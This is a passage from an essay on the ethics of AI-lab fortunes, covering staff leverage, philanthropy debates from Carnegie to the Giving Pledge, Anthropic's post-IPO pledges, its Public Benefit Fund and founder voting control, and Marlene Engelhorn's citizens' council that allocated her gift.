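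Staff have more power together than alone. One engineer who refuses to work on a model may simply be replaced, but Brookings' *Researchers United?* argues that losing many of the few people who know how to build the best models would seriously harm labs. It suggests that staff could demand an elected representative on the board, or a council that executives have to consult. Employees acted together in a different way in July 2026, with a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

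A staff representative would be a useful check, but the interests of staff can differ from the public's. Some researchers earn $5 million or more a year, and a pause could cost them a great deal. They might be well placed to warn of a danger without being the right people to decide how much danger everybody else should accept.

Whether someone should stay at a lab depends on what they can still change there. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in 2026 and said the moment needed "a degree of humility that isn't natural" for people who had succeeded through confidence. He thought he should have stayed to fight for a different culture, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. Christiano joined the foundation's board that same autumn because he thought OpenAI could still reduce the danger. Unlike Robinson, he has a seat on a committee that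 can stop a release.

Most employees have less power than Christiano, and a large salary makes it easy for them to overestimate how much good they do by staying. An engineer could guard against this by listing what would make her leave, such as a manager hiding a test result from the safety committee, and giving a copy of the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

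## What the positions demand of wealthy donors

In his 1889 essay "The Gospel of Wealth", Andrew Carnegie argued that the rich should give away the money their families don't need while they are still alive. He thought that leaving it to their children would probably spoil the children, and that people who left it to the public in their wills deserved little credit, since they would have taken it with them if they could. He wanted governments to tax large estates heavily to encourage the rich to give sooner. "The man who dies thus rich dies disgraced", he wrote. According to The New Indian Express, he gave away about $350 million, the bulk of his fortune.

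Carnegie thought giving was a strict duty, but he left how to give entirely to the giver. He believed that people would waste most of the money if they got it in small sums, and that the talent that had made him rich qualified him to choose something better, such as a library. Homestead, Pennsylvania, got a Carnegie library in 1898, but the workers at his company's steelworks there might have disagreed with him. In 1892 the company had locked out union members after they refused a pay cut, and several people died in fighting between the workers and the company's hired guards.

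The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, asks much the same of today's billionaires. Signatories publicly promise to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. The promise is not legally binding, and signatories choose the causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

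### Gifts as power and gifts as repayment

In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, announced on a television talk show that he would give $100 million to reform the schools of Newark, New Jersey. Many parents there learned of the plan from the broadcast. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that gifts can be objectionable even when they do good. Donors may gain influence over matters that citizens should settle as equals, or may treat recipients as unable to judge their own interests. Like Kolodny, she is concerned with some people standing above others, so better test scores in Newark wouldn't fully answer her objection.

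Rob Reich, another political theorist, points out in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations answer to almost nobody. Customers can leave a bad shop and voters can remove a bad mayor, but a charity that thinks its donor's programme is foolish will often keep quiet because it wants the next grant. The public also helps to pay for these gifts. If a donor's tax bill falls by $35 for every $100 she gives, a $1 billion gift reduces tax revenue by $350 million, and she alone decides how to spend that money.

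Chiara Cordelli questions whether some of these payments are gifts. She argues that where governments have failed to secure justice, rich people hold more than they would under fair rules, and that giving back the excess is a form of repair. Someone returning a stolen bicycle doesn't get to give it to whoever seems most deserving. If Cordelli is right, donors have much less choice than they would under an imperfect duty. Even a sceptic like Narveson accepts that people must repair the harm they do.

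Finding out who is owed what is difficult but sometimes possible. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies it had downloaded. The authors qualified regardless of merit or need. But nobody has a list of the translators and illustrators who have lost work to AI, and it isn't clear that all of them have a claim, since a company doesn't normally owe compensation to competitors whose customers it wins.

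### The defence of the donor's choice

Reich also gives one of the best arguments for foundations. Politicians want results before the next election and companies want a profit, so neither has much reason to pay for an experiment that may fail or take thirty years. A donor can pay for it, and if it works, the public can decide whether to adopt it. In the 1950s, the heiress Katharine McCormick financed much of the research that led to the contraceptive pill. Some American states still restricted contraception then, and a vote on her spending might well have stopped it.

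Donors can also act quickly. In April 2020 a privately funded programme called Fast Grants set out to answer scientists' applications for Covid research funding within 48 hours. When many donors support different causes, money also reaches people whose needs would never win majority support, such as the speakers of a dying language.

These arguments get weaker as gifts get larger. A city can still reject an idea after an experiment in three schools, but a $100 million gift may change the whole school system before anyone knows whether the idea works. Variety also depends on donors disagreeing, and many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that charities tend to reorient their programmes "toward where the money is". A museum or a youth club might then lose funding even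 if nobody decided that it should.

Defenders of ownership argue that if a woman may spend $200 million on a yacht without asking anybody, she may spend it on a hospital. Criticising her only when she is generous looks like the mistake Dhyani described, of blaming whoever gets involved. This is a good reply to anyone who would prefer the yacht, but the hospital, unlike the yacht, may determine which operations other people can get. Saunders-Hastings objects to the power that comes with the gift, so the donor can meet much of the objection by giving the same sum in a different way.

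### What the AI fortunes have promised

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. A month earlier, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it had announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of its shares. The fund would have been worth $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that Olson (2026) used in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Its market value has been lower. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the fund's 846.8 million shares at about $74 billion on 23 November.

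The fund is one of several very large promises, which differ in how firmly they bind the people who made them.

| Promise | Approximate value | What binds the donor | Progress by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a company it owns | No timetable for giving |
| Gifts by Anthropic's staff, with the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Written rules for the match; staff can't take back shares already in a charitable fund | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring |
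| Pledges by Anthropic's seven founders of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the listing price | Nothing | Dates, amounts and recipients undecided |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI | $130 billion in October 2025 | The foundation is a charity and owns the shares | Grants that are small beside the stake |
| Elon Musk's promise of one SpaceX share for every American child | $11 billion | Nothing | Due in 2027 |

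Very little of this has reached anyone. In November Anthropic promised $50 million to charities around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes. That money didn't come from the Public Benefit Fund.

The founders have a good excuse for the delay, because they agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. But this doesn't explain why they haven't made their pledges binding. As Canelakes reports, Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders could sign a contract now to hand over the shares later, as a company would under the Windfall Clause. Someone who is certain to keep a promise gives up little by making it enforceable, and a binding pledge would let the charities plan.

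Anthropic's own fund is firmer, but it is less independent than it sounds because it is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The New Indian Express points out that a charitable foundation has to give away some of its assets every year and make its tax returns public, but a company like this doesn't. In Wolfolds's words, "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". The structure also lets the fund pay people directly as well as through charities. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, chose a similar one in 2015 when they pledged 99% of their Facebook shares. Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts, and promises to report on the fund's work and say more about who will run it.

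The fund also depends on Anthropic's share price. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares. If it did so after the first rise, the fund would hold about 7% of a company worth 50% more, and its value would more than double. This resembles the rising bands of the Windfall Clause, except that the board can decline. It also gives charities a reason to hope that Anthropic grows fast, although its chief executive called for the industry to slow down a few months earlier. If a pause in training cut the share price by a third, the fund would lose about $25 billion. Selling the shares gradually and holding other investments would reduce this conflict.

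### Whether 80% is in proportion

Each of Anthropic's founders was due to hold about 240 million shares after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so a founder who honors the pledge will give away about $16 billion and keep $4 billion.

This is eight times the tenth of wealth that many generous people aim to give. The size of the sacrifice is much harder to judge. If well-being follows the logarithm of wealth, the founder sacrifices as much well-being as a teacher with $100,000 who gives away $80,000. If an extra dollar loses three-quarters of its value to him each time his wealth doubles, and the same holds for the teacher, he sacrifices only as much as if the teacher gave away $2. Under Singer's principle, he should keep giving in either case, because he could give away most of the remaining $4 billion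 before losing anything comparable to a child's life.

If power makes duties stricter, the pledge is too weak, since the founders may withdraw it for any reason or none. And if power brings a wider range of duties, the pledged percentage leaves out the most important thing they hold, which is voting control. Founder LLC, a company the seven control by majority vote, holds a single share that carries 50.1% of Anthropic's votes on important matters. They could give away every other share they own and keep those votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust limits this control by choosing a majority of the directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, may also vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors advise on where the money goes.

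Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A defender of stewardship could add that charities with voting shares might side with investors who wanted more profit and fewer safety tests. That is a reason to separate the votes from the shares, but not a reason to give the votes to the same seven people. Separating them also removes one possible excuse for leaving the pledges revocable, because the founders don't need their own shares to protect the company's mission.

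### Choosing between a translator and a child with malaria

Suppose a founder has $50,000 left to give. She could pay to retrain a translator in Lisbon who lost his work to AI models, or she could fund malaria prevention. At $5,000 per life saved, roughly what the best charities have achieved, malaria prevention would save ten children.

The capacity principle favours the children. Peter Singer takes this view of the new fortunes, which he calls a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. The nearness argument gives the translator a stronger claim, because the founder helped to build the system that replaced him. Anthropic has named addressing AI's effects on workers as one possible use of its fund. If the founder owes the translator compensation, she can't cancel the debt by giving to someone poorer, any more than she could refuse to pay her plumber because a famine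 had started. If she only took part in a change that hurt him, his claim is weaker and the ten children should probably come first.

Donors also have to compare lives. In 2010 Dario Amodei, then a doctoral student explaining his own donation, wrote that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". A former White House official recently quoted this as an example of Anthropic's "insane beliefs". But anyone who chooses between a programme that saves infants and one that saves adults has to make a similar comparison, and Amodei at least made his openly. The sums are now much larger, and a mistaken ratio that would have misdirected a few thousand dollars of a student's money could, in a $16 billion fund, decide which diseases whole countries treat.

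GiveWell, which recommends charities, has tried to correct for this. It paid for a survey of about 2,000 people in poor parts of Ghana and Kenya, who tended to place more value on saving a young child than an adult. It then gave their answers some weight in its calculations. This is only consultation, because GiveWell still decides how much the answers count. Even so, the humility argument strongly supports consulting them, because they knew far more than the donors about what a death means in their own villages.

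### Cash, shares and a public stake

Donors can easily leave some decisions to recipients. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives unconditional cash to poor households, lets them choose between a roof, a cow and school fees, though the donor still picks the country and the villages. Pollard's report also shows that large sums need preparation, since recipients must have a phone to get the money. GiveDirectly sells them one for about $15, usually taken out of the first payment, and has had to build up a supply chain to provide many more. So a donor who waits until a charity can use her money well isn't necessarily being stingy.

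Musk criticised Anthropic's fund and recommended giving shares directly to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* calculates that his promise of a share to "every kid in America" would reach about 73 million children, though he hasn't explained how he would deliver it. Families would choose how to use the money, which answers much of the complaint about donors' power. But each share would be worth about $148, too little to make much difference to most families. Together, the children would own roughly half of one per cent of SpaceX, so they would have almost no influence over it. Children in other countries, such as Nigeria, would get nothing, although Musk's companies may change their lives as much.

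Senator Bernie Sanders would take the choice away from the donors. On 1 June 2026 he proposed an American sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund like the one that pays Alaskans a yearly share of their state's oil money, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). His bill would give the public a 50% stake in AI companies. Half of Anthropic would have been worth about $750 billion at the listing price. The company's own promises cover about a fifth of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

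Someone who objects to domination would favour such a law mainly because the public would hold its stake by right, not as a gift. Cordelli's argument also favours public institutions over private choice. Nozick would object that the owners had done nothing to forfeit half their property. Investors might also put less money into the next invention, and a government that owned half of every AI lab would profit from the companies it was supposed to regulate. Voting shares would give the government a great deal of control, while non-voting shares would give citizens benefits but leave the decisions to the founders. Either way, the gains would go to Americans and not to people in other countries.

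A donor can't pass a law by herself, but she can decline to fund campaigns against one. In the meantime, she can give away her money in a way that doesn't leave her in charge of it.

### A council chosen by lot

Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress descended from the founder of the chemical company BASF, thought it was wrong that she had inherited a fortune without working for it or paying tax on it, since Austria had abolished its inheritance tax in 2008. She campaigned for the tax to return. In 2024, she also gave away €25 million, about 90% of her inheritance, and let strangers decide who got it.

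Her team invited 10,000 randomly chosen people in Austria aged 16 or over. From those who replied, it chose 50 who together resembled the population in traits such as age, income and education. They met in Salzburg on six weekends between March and June, where experts informed them and moderators ran the discussions. Each member received €1,200 a weekend, plus travel costs and help with childcare or interpreting, so that people who would otherwise have had to stay at home or work could attend.

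Engelhorn had no veto. The rules excluded profit-making businesses and unconstitutional or inhumane purposes. If the members had failed to agree on a widely supported plan, the money would have gone back to her. They agreed to divide it among 77 organisations. The largest sum, about €1.6 million, went to a nature conservation society. Other sums went to charities for homeless people and to a think tank that argues for taxing wealth.

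The council shows that a donor can fairly cheaply give up the decision about where the money goes, as well as the money itself. Paying its 50 members €1,200 for each of six weekends comes to €360,000, less than 2% of the sum the members gave away, though staff, experts and hotels added to the cost.

The council didn't remove all of Engelhorn's influence. She chose the country, the method and the organisers, and whoever picks the experts can affect what a council concludes. Some people may also suspect that members who knew her opinions were kinder to a think tank that shared them. The rest of Austria couldn't vote the council out, as they could a government. But its fifty members, chosen by lot, have no fortune to protect and no further grants to offer, so people have little reason to flatter or fear them once the council has ended.

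Anthropic could not copy this exactly, because its fund is so large that it would need more than 2,000 councils of the same size. A council could instead decide how to divide the money among broad purposes, such as malaria, displaced workers and AI safety research, and let professional staff choose individual grants. Anthropic could keep control of a tenth for urgent needs and for experiments that a council might be too cautious to support. To really give up control of the rest, it would have to bind itself to the council's decisions before it knew what the members wanted.

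A follower of Singer would hesitate here. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion could save 200,000 people. If a council spent half of it on sports stadiums, 100,000 of those people would die because the donor had left the decision to others. She could prevent this by allowing only projects that meet a standard she sets, but the stricter her standard, the less power she shares. She would do better to choose the council's members more carefully. Engelhorn drew hers from Austria, where hardly anyone catches malaria. Parents from places where children often die of it would be much less likely to vote for the stadiums.
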